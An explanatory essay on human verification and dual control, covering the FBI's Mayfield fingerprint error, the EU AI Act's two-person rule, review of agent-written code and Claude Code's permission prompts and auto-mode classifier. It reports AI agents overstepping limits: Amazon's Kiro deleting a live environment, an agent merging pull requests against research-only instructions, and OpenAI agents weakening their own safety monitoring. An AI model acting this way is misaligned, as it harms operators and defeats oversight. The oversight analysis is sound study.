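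The same thing could happen to a second examiner who didn't know Green's conclusion, because both would be comparing the same blurred print with the same misleading candidate. Keeping the first result secret therefore removes only one source of dependence between their errors.

The FBI asked a panel of seven outside experts to review the case, and some of them thought the examiners had trusted the computer too much. The Inspector General disagreed, because Green had searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. The program had also ranked Mayfield only fourth on its list. These are good reasons to doubt that the examiners trusted the computer blindly, but an examiner can be skeptical of most candidates and still be unprepared for an exceptionally close one.

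### Does the order of the list matter?

In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) varied the matching print's position in lists of candidates to test whether position affects experts' decisions. They gave 23 fingerprint examiners a total of 3,680 lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, for 55,200 comparisons in all.

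The matching print's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or wrongly called the comparison inconclusive. Examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the correct print appeared further down. Since the researchers had changed the order themselves, the examiners' errors can't simply reflect a better match at the top.

A laboratory could shuffle the list and hide the scores, but examiners would then take longer to find the right print, which the system usually ranks first. Shuffling wouldn't have revealed Daoud, who wasn't on any list. It also wouldn't help a verifier like Massey, who judges one candidate the first examiner has already selected.

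### What the verifier knew

Several members of the panel said knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later checks, but the Inspector General did not find enough evidence for this. Massey did not depend on Green for work or promotion, and he waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. He declined to be interviewed and left no notes of his reasoning, so investigators couldn't tell how closely he had looked.

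The Inspector General also gave weight to the agreement of Moses, who was independent of the FBI laboratory and had no reason to please its examiners. But Moses knew their conclusion, and he later said that after finding eight matching points, "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". His agreement is therefore good evidence that the error didn't require pressure from colleagues, but much weaker evidence that knowing the first result made no difference.

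The Spanish examiners also knew the FBI's conclusion, but they rejected it. The Spanish police had doubted from the start that an American was involved, because their other suspects were local Moroccans. A check can therefore work even when the checkers know the first conclusion, at least when they belong to another organization and already find that conclusion surprising.

Wieners said his respect for Green and Massey had biased his review. He also said that since becoming unit chief in 2001 he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier, although the unit had made thousands of identifications. The Inspector General thought this could mean either that the first examiners were careful or that verification was ineffective.

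If the first verifier declined to confirm a match, supervisors could also ask another examiner, and nobody had to record the refusal. According to the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), this was one of several possible sources of bias. A match needed only one verifier's agreement, even if another had declined, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy.

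### Blind verification

In blind verification, the second examiner does not know the first examiner's result. This is hard to arrange if a laboratory verifies only positive identifications, because the second examiner learns the first examiner's result from the request itself.

An internal FBI review team proposed one blind verification for each report, with decoy prints mixed in. In up to 10 percent of these blind packages, none of the prints would match. The Inspector General's office pointed out that examiners might recognize which verification was blind and take less care with the others. It suggested putting non-matching decoys into a small percentage of all verifications and having someone other than the first examiner choose them. The decoys would have to be difficult to rule out, though, and one of the office's consultants warned that very close look-alikes are hard to find.

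By 2011 the FBI was using blind verification in cases where it thought the risk of error was greatest, such as those with only one fingerprint. Mayfield's case would probably have qualified. In ordinary cases, a supervisor chose the verifier, who still received the first examiner's notes and conclusion. All verifiers had to document their own examination on unmarked photographs.

The FBI also began requiring examiners to record the features of a crime-scene print before they look at any candidate. If they notice another feature during the comparison, they mark it on a second photograph. A reviewer can then see which features an examiner found only after seeing the candidate. In Mayfield's case, this record might have exposed the five false points. It also addresses circular reasoning more directly than blind verification does.

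When examiners disagree, FBI procedure requires them to discuss the case and try to reach agreement. In 2006 the Inspector General warned that a verifier might be "talked into" a match this way, as reluctant officials in Schikora's bribery experiment sometimes were, and suggested giving a disputed print to new examiners who would start again.

### What Article 14(5) requires

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, reject their output and stay aware of automation bias. The article describes this bias as a tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Awareness may not be enough, since students in Skitka's experiment who had learned about automation bias still followed many wrong instructions.

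Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face from a street camera against a database. In the text reproduced by Blue Note Logic, a company that sells compliance software, the organization using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

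The Act doesn't define "separately". Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, allows the two people to belong to the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. It adds that automatic records of their separate verifications in the system's logs could be sufficient. So each person must verify the match, and a single joint signature would not be enough. But the wording doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer, so a second check made with knowledge of that answer would probably comply.

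This article of the Act also sets no test for competence or training. A sensible reading is that each person must be able to recognize a wrong match of the kind the system produces, much as the nuclear two-person rule requires people who can detect a wrong act. Experience comparing faces would not qualify someone to compare fingerprints. Authority should mean that the person can refuse to confirm a match without a superior's permission.

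The two-person requirement does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, but only if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. An exemption may be practical where, for example, a border post has one officer on duty at night. But a false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so a broad exemption would remove the second check from some of the people who need it most. The rest of Article 14 would still apply to exempted systems.

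It is unclear whether the rule would cover a search like the FBI's. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act defines biometric data to include fingerprint data. The European Commission's *Recital 17* describes remote identification as comparing people against a database without their active involvement, "typically at a distance". Someone who leaves a print on a bag takes no active part in the later search. However, Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions* reports that negotiators put the word "remote" back into a draft after member states realized that the law would otherwise cover fingerprints.

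### When the rule takes effect

The two-person rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, citing delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for enforcing the Act. National Law Review reports that the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

Remote biometric identification is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date when the rules start to apply to systems on that list. The postponement includes systems used in law enforcement.

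### Mayfield's case under the EU rule

If the rule had applied to the FBI in 2004, the laboratory would probably have complied. Green and Massey were both trained, experienced examiners, and Massey confirmed the match before the surveillance began. The table compares the causes and possible causes of the error with the rule.

| Cause or possible cause | Would the rule remove it? |
|---|---|
| The search found an unusually close look-alike | No, both people would judge the same candidate |
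| Mayfield's print influenced how examiners read the blurred one | No, the rule doesn't require them to record its features first |
| Examiners accepted weak explanations for differences | Not reliably, since several experts accepted them |
| The verifier knew the first result | Only if "separately" meant blind |
| The FBI dismissed the Spanish laboratory's result | No, two confirmations would still be enough |

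The rule would make more difference in an organization that acts on a computer's match after one person has glanced at it. It would also prevent a manager like Wieners from counting as one of the two if he had only read the others' results. But it doesn't cover what should happen when someone refuses to confirm a match. If an organization can keep asking until two people agree, a refusal may have little effect.

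Blind verification might have helped, though the evidence is mixed. On the night of 23 May, Stephen Meagher, an FBI unit chief who had not worked on the identification, examined the print separately from his colleagues. He could not explain its differences from either Mayfield's print or Daoud's and declared it unsuitable for identification. A similar decision in March would have spared Mayfield. But Meagher knew the match was in dispute, which a blind verifier in March would not have known. The FBI also later accepted that the print was good enough to identify Daoud.

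The FBI could also test the match by looking for other evidence connecting Mayfield with the bombings. By mid-April, after weeks of surveillance and covert searches, investigators had found none. They had also found no record of foreign travel, and his passport had expired. They still trusted the match, and considered whether he had traveled under a false name or touched the bag in the United States before someone took it to Spain. Article 14(5) requires two people to verify an identification, but it doesn't require either of them to consider evidence beyond the match itself.

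## The AWS outage and the review of AI-written code

In December 2025, Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a 13-hour outage in part of China. It affected a service that shows customers what they are spending. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused the outage. Amazon blamed a user's error. By both accounts, someone was working with permissions broad enough to take down a live service.

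### Kiro and the deleted environment

According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the outage told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions as those operators. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although AWS would normally have required it.

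Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. The outage affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customers asked about it. AWS told The Stack that Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

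The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon coding tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive step and a badly configured role can let it go ahead. Amazon is right that a narrower role would have prevented the deletion, whoever chose it. But permissions that are safe for an engineer may not be safe for an agent, because an agent may not hesitate, as an engineer usually would, before deleting a live environment to solve a smaller problem. The company relies on that hesitation when it grants an engineer the permission.

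It is unclear whether Kiro requested approval before deleting the environment. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention", which suggests that nobody reviewed the step. Amazon's statements describe Kiro's default setting but not the setting the engineer had chosen.

Amazon then introduced several safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack noted that the company had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. A peer who approves an engineer's access for the afternoon can't know which commands an agent will choose an hour later. Reviewing each change would give the peer a chance to object to a deletion.

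Peers may have a lot to review. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro and was tracking how many employees used it.

### The dispute over senior sign-off

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site failed for about six hours, one of four serious incidents in a week. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's technology, for a meeting about the incidents. It described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper reported that, under the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated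 code* calls this a new requirement, separate from the company's ordinary code reviews.

Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘Proceed with caution’* that Amazon denied requiring these engineers to get senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. In its own post, Amazon also called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false." It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

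Other documents make the denial harder to interpret. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document, with the reference to AI deleted from the later one. It also cites CNBC's report that Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers needed two reviews before releasing a change.

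If the two-review rule covered all changes to those systems, Amazon could have tightened its reviews without adopting a rule about AI. Or the sign-off requirement in the note may have been a plan that never took effect. Either explanation would fit the newspaper's documents and Amazon's denial, but neither has been confirmed.

Senior sign-off might have prevented the wiki incident if the senior engineer had remembered that the wiki was out of date and rejected the advice. But an engineer who checked the advice against the same wiki page would have found that the AI had quoted it correctly.

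### Is the person who instructs an agent its checker?

Suppose an engineer tells an agent to delete every account that has been inactive for six months, forgetting that some customers log in only once a year to do their taxes. The agent writes code that does exactly this, and the engineer approves it because it matches the instruction. The engineer could have caught a coding error, such as six days instead of six months, but will probably miss the mistake in the instruction because they are only checking the code against it.

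The engineer is therefore a checker of the agent's work but a maker of the plan. This doesn't protect against a dishonest engineer, who could tell an agent to add a backdoor and then approve the result, much like a bank employee who holds both passwords. If dual control is meant to prevent one person from acting alone, the person who instructs the agent has to count as a co-maker, and someone else has to be the checker.

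GitHub requires someone other than the person who asked Copilot for a pull request to approve it. According to earlier instructions from GitHub, the requester can still approve it too, but under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* this approval "won't count toward the required number". Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks* explains that the aim is to ensure an independent review.

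But the other reviewer does not have to be human. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's code reviewer submit approvals that count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. Where it is on, a required approval no longer shows that a second person has looked at the code.

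Many open-source projects also hold a person responsible for what an agent submits. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects. About 78 percent of these policies allowed AI-assisted contributions, and 74 percent required human involvement.

A rule about who may approve is hard to enforce when agents use people's accounts. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. The company required every change to its main code to be approved from an account other than the author's. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes not made by automated bots met this requirement.

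But 71 of them, or 27 percent, relied solely on approvals that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of these cases, the code also carried markers showing that an agent had worked on it. GitHub's records showed one person approving another's work, although an agent had done at least part of both the coding and the review.

In some of those 71 cases, Manji had decided to approve the change and told an agent to submit the approval. Manji left the other decisions to the agents and kept no record of which were which. An auditor would have trouble telling who had decided, just as a bank inspector would have trouble telling from a log which of two employees had acted if they shared a password. This is one small company's experience, and other teams may keep their agents' accounts separate, but it shows that a team can enforce its approval rule perfectly without knowing whether a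 person made the decision.

Agents may also do things that nobody told them to do. In August an agent at Bashi AI merged two pull requests, although its instructions were to do research and take no action. The team learned of this from a routine query, not from the agent's report. According to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, OpenAI described two cases in October 2026 in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, though nobody had authorized this. The person who gave the instructions is not the maker of such a step and could be a real checker of it, but only if the agent has to stop and show them the step before taking it.

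### How the answer changes the statistics

Counting the person who instructs an agent as its checker also changes whether agent-written code appears to get more or less independent review than human-written code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined pull requests from 2,860 public GitHub projects that had both agent-written and human-written ones. They recorded which people took part in the discussion of each merged pull request, calculated the shares for each project and averaged them across projects.

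| Who reviewed the change | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| No human | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the person who invoked the agent, or the human author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who invoked the agent counts as a checker, 65.5 percent of agent-written changes had an independent human review, compared with 48 percent of human-written ones. The agent figure drops to 25.4 percent if that person counts as a maker. The lower figure is the relevant one for protection against a bad instruction or a dishonest employee. The higher one is closer to the right measure for catching an agent's coding errors, though taking part in a discussion doesn't prove that someone read the code.

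*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that accounts often merge the pull requests they submit, and do so more often when an agent wrote the code. The same account had submitted and merged 77.5 percent of merged agent-written pull requests, compared with 57.6 percent of human-written ones.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61 percent of 33,596 agent-written pull requests. This may be because the projects that used agents most reviewed little code of any kind. In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, 29 percent of the agent-written ones had no review, compared with 35 percent of the human-written ones. Reviews by AI also complicate the count.

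However, most of those reviews came from AI. Only 8 percent of the reviewed agent-written pull requests had reviews from humans alone, compared with 25 percent of the human-written ones. But many others had reviews from both humans and AI. With these included, about 30 percent of all agent-written pull requests in the shared projects had some human review, compared with 31 percent of human-written ones.

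The content of the reviews differed more. About 26 percent of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. Someone who gives such an instruction may have found a real fault, but is also helping to make the next version. Duma and colleagues put most other human comments in one category that included both detailed criticism and a bare "thanks", so their figures don't show how closely anyone read the code.

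### Merge rates and review times

Agarwal and colleagues point out that studies disagree about whether projects accept agent-written pull requests more or less readily than human-written ones. Even if the studies agreed, the merge rate would be of little help in judging the reviewers, just as a bank's approval rate doesn't show how many bad payments its checkers catch. Projects may give agents easier tasks, and users may discard an agent's worst attempts before anyone else sees them.

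Agent-written changes are merged faster than human-written ones. Agarwal and colleagues found that in May 2025 the median agent-written pull request took about 20 minutes to merge, compared with about five hours for a human-written one. By early 2026, the medians were two to three hours for agent-written pull requests and about eight hours for human-written ones. Half of the agent-written pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38 percent of the human-written ones. Some of these fast approvals may have been formalities, but a person who watched the agent work may have reviewed the code before the pull request existed.

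*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged pull requests written by agents. In 79 percent, there was no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. People had visibly intervened in 29 of 49 pull requests by Copilot but in only 1 of 167 by OpenAI's Codex. A gap this large more likely reflects how people use the two tools than careless review of Codex's work, since someone can correct an agent privately before opening a pull request.

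When people do discuss AI-written code, they may take longer to settle it. Rahman and colleagues' *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 percent more rounds of human review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. This is compatible with many agent-written pull requests getting no discussion, because the study counted rounds only in existing conversations.

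According to Agarwal and colleagues, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 12 percent in February 2026, close to the rate for human-written ones. They also cite research by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented less over time. Both trends could be real, because a project can start requiring a review of every change while each reviewer pays less attention, as would be expected from the laboratory experiments on reliable partners.

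### Faults that get past the review

About 4.5 percent of merged agent-written pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, according to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026). This was 1.62 times the rate for human-written ones, which works out to about 2.8 percent. The difference could come from worse code, weaker review or a different mix of tasks. The figures leave out faults that nobody found within a month.

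Records such as the amount of review activity did little to distinguish the pull requests that later needed a fix from the others. A project therefore can't rely on such records to choose which agent-written changes deserve a closer look, and a person or another program has to read the code.

Some faults are hard to see even then, because the evidence is outside the changed code. An agent may write a new function for converting dates when the project already has one. The new function passes its tests, but if both functions contain the same bug, a programmer who later fixes one may not know about the other. Reviewers usually look at the added and deleted lines, which don't include the existing function.

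Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured this kind of redundancy in 617 pull requests from one project, crewAI. They used an AI model to represent each function as a list of numbers, so functions with similar purposes had similar lists even if their wording differed. For each pull request, they compared every new function with every existing one and kept the highest similarity score. They excluded functions that a programmer had only moved or renamed.

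The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for humans, so at least in this project, agents were more likely to write code that already existed. But the score measures resemblance, so a score nearly twice as high doesn't mean agents wrote twice as much redundant code.

Huang and colleagues then used another model to classify the emotions in reviewers' comments on pull requests from a larger group of 3,858 Python projects. Comments on agent-written pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised, than comments on human-written ones. They concluded that plausible-looking code may make reviewers less vigilant and so let redundancy build up unnoticed.

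The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The researchers did not test whether reviewers reacted favorably to the redundant pull requests in particular, and a reviewer can reject a change in neutral language. People may also write differently to a machine than to a colleague. The finding about redundancy is more useful because reviewers can check whether the project already has code that does the same job.

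### Do reviewers treat AI-written code more cautiously?

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. Most had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 65 percent said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 44 percent said they would withhold approval from an AI-written change if they still had doubts at the end of a review, compared with 19 percent for a human-written one.

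They also wanted different evidence for AI-written changes. Fifty-five percent said that working through the critical cases themselves would be enough to justify approval, compared with 29 percent for human-written changes. They relied less on test coverage, which is sensible when an agent writes both the code and its tests.

But these are self-reports, and the survey put the questions about human and AI authors side by side, which may have encouraged respondents to give different answers. *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarizes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision to a piece of code. Whether the revision was labeled as written by a human or an AI had no clear effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

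The experiment tested single revisions rather than whole pull requests, so the label might matter more in ordinary work, where reviewers of AI-written code may also have no colleague to question. But if developers behave as they did in the experiment, asking agents for smaller and simpler changes will prevent more mistaken approvals than labeling their code as AI-written.

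## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run shell commands, often on the user's own machine, where a wrong command can delete files or publish a password within seconds. In March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asked the user by default before every file write and shell command, so the agent was the maker and the user was the checker. Anthropic has since handed most of this checking to an AI model, partly because users were approving almost everything.

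### What the user sees

A prompt for a shell command shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and the command itself, such as "npm test". An example prompt in Anthropic's documentation offers four answers.

| Answer | Effect |
|---|---|
| Yes | Runs the command once |
| Yes, and don't ask again | Runs it and saves a rule allowing similar commands in this project |
| Yes, and switch to auto mode | Runs it and lets an AI model review later actions |
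| No | Refuses the command |

Two of the three ways to approve also reduce the number of later prompts. A refusal without a comment usually stops the agent until the user gives new instructions, so someone in a hurry has an extra reason to approve. If the user refuses with a comment, the agent treats the comment as the reason and continues working.

Users can also ask for a plan before the work begins. The agent then explores the project and proposes changes, but normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can approve the plan and let the agent carry it out under automatic review, approve it but check each edit, or ask for changes to it.

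### Approved commands and rejected plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93 percent of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 percent by August. Anthropic suspects that many people approve by reflex, but careful users would also approve nearly all prompts because most commands are harmless.

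Users rejected 39 percent of plans, so they are willing to turn the agent down. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the work in ordinary language and users can compare it with what they wanted. A command may be hard to read, and it arrives in the middle of the work, perhaps after dozens of others.

However, rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a better one, such as when a user prefers a different design. The 39 percent therefore shows that users engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in one.

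By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. About 5 percent allowed every shell command. Another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete or send files just as a shell command can. Writing such a rule is similar to a bank's checker signing a stack of blank payment forms.

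Sixty-two percent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command or used a mode that skips the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Repeated approval may come from fatigue, so it is weak evidence that a user wants a standing rule. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Let the Agent Do It?*, for which they interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules written by the users blocked less of the agent's overreach than case-by-case approval or review by an AI model. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

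Users who approve commands quickly may be counting on a later review of the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. But a command can delete a database or expose a password without changing any of the code the developer later reads.

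In the survey, developers who were aware of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who were not. Awareness isn't necessarily the cause, because heavy users may both hear about more problems and face more prompts.

### Commands without their effects

Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports about coding agents mishandling files, 97 of them about Claude Code. Of the 290 reports, 158 described incidents with confirmed harm. The rest described security flaws, some of which researchers had shown could cause harm.

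The researchers counted user review as a cause in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not given the user enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both). The prompts showed commands but not their effects on files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code setup.py contains.

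Some of these failures had little to do with inattention, since reading the command more slowly would not have revealed what was in the script. The counts don't measure how often prompts fail, because people rarely publish a report about a prompt that worked and the reports came from 13 different agents.

The same command can also be safe in one project and destructive in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to remove the files left over from building a program and build it again. The agent proposes `make clean && make` in two projects. The command deletes only the leftover files in one project, but in the other, the project's settings make it delete the source code and its history.

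The researchers tested how much it helps to see a command's effects before approving it, using an AI model as the checker. They gave it dangerous tasks and harmless versions with identical commands. When the model had only the conversation and the command, 17.6 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8 percent of the harmless versions. When the researchers first ran each command in an isolated environment and showed the model which files had changed, harm fell to 7.8 percent and mistaken blocks to 1.0 percent.

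A person would probably benefit from the same information. At Citibank, the checker who approved the Revlon payment recognized the mistake the next morning, when he saw where the money had gone.

### How auto mode checks an action

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in August. According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. In the older Manual mode, the user approves each action.

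In auto mode, Claude Code allows routine actions such as reading files and sends riskier ones to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each one. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations to keep the agent from influencing the classifier to make a bad decision, whereas Citibank's reviewers had read one another's assurances.

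The classifier first makes a quick pass that leans towards blocking, then a slower pass that reconsiders only the flagged actions. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

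An action goes ahead if either pass accepts it, as in Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy. The second pass therefore allows many good actions that the first rejected, but also more bad ones. The 17 percent is based on only about 9 of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. The user would have an advantage in judging this, because they know what they meant.

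### The test with 1,053 people

For its August announcement, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behavior it measured. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

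The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
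| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could have stopped the command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent. Adding the person would have raised the detection rate by only about half a percentage point.

The people's low detection rate explains much of this, but not all of it. If their refusals had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught 13.6 percent of its 116 misses, or about 16. They caught 6, and a shortfall this large would rarely happen by chance. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence predicts about 8 catches, so catching only 6 suggests even stronger dependence, though 6 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

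The combined figure also assumes that people would be just as careful if they knew a classifier was checking the same command. In Cymek's experiments, people checked less when a reliable partner had already checked the same work. In any case, Claude Code normally sends an action either to the user or to the classifier.

### Did the testers stop reading?

The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers were also at a disadvantage because each saw only one planted command among many ordinary prompts.

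However, the two groups may differ in more than session length. Someone who approves everything without reading will get through more prompts in an hour than someone who reads each one, so a command planted after 50 prompts would reach a larger share of the careless testers than of the careful ones. Unless the vendor chose the position at random and nearly everyone reached it, the decline reflects both fatigue and differences between people.

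The ordinary refusal rate is a baseline for the 5 percent. Claude Code's users refuse about 3 percent of all prompts, so a person who refused prompts at random at that rate would stop about 3 percent of the dangerous ones. This suggests that testers early in a session were noticing some of the danger, while those who had seen 50 prompts were doing little better than chance. The comparison is rough because the testers and the ordinary users were different people with different tasks.

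### What the test can't settle

Anthropic was assessing its own product and had a commercial interest in showing that auto mode was safe. An outside vendor ran the sessions, which helps, but Anthropic designed the comparison and published the results. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it would have allowed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

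The testers also had less reason to worry than a programmer at work. They were using a special environment, so a deleted file was not their own, and they may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what an engineer would catch on their own company's systems, although the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large to dismiss.

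All the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and the announcement doesn't give the number of different commands. If the vendor used only a few, the classifier's 89 percent rests on less evidence than 1,053 decisions would suggest. The classifier and the agent usually both run on Claude models, so they might share misunderstandings. The test would not reveal these because it used planted commands instead of the agent's own mistakes.

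The classifier does much worse when the danger is less clear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on tasks whose instructions were deliberately ambiguous about, for example, exactly what the agent should change. Auto mode let through 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped, including some that never reached the classifier. Of the actions that the classifier evaluated and should have blocked, it missed 70 percent. These tasks were meant to be difficult, so the figures don't apply to ordinary work. Nobody gave the same tasks to human users, who might have done better if they had written the instructions.

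### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use. In May and June 2026 it examined sessions that its safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a live database, for example, scored 7 for severity.

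Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained harm at least that severe that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If, for example, the monitoring flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions per 10,000. Auto mode would then look slightly worse. Anthropic has not published the number of sessions it flagged in each mode, so either mode could have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions.

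People also chose their own mode, and those working on live systems may have preferred manual approval, which would give manual sessions more opportunities for serious harm. A difference in session length could instead make manual approval look safer, because an agent that works longer has more time to do damage. The production data are consistent with auto mode being safer, but the experiment is much better evidence.

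### When the human sees only the exceptions

In auto mode, users see few of the classifier's decisions as they happen. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Users can also approve an action from a list of recently blocked ones, which lets the agent try it again.

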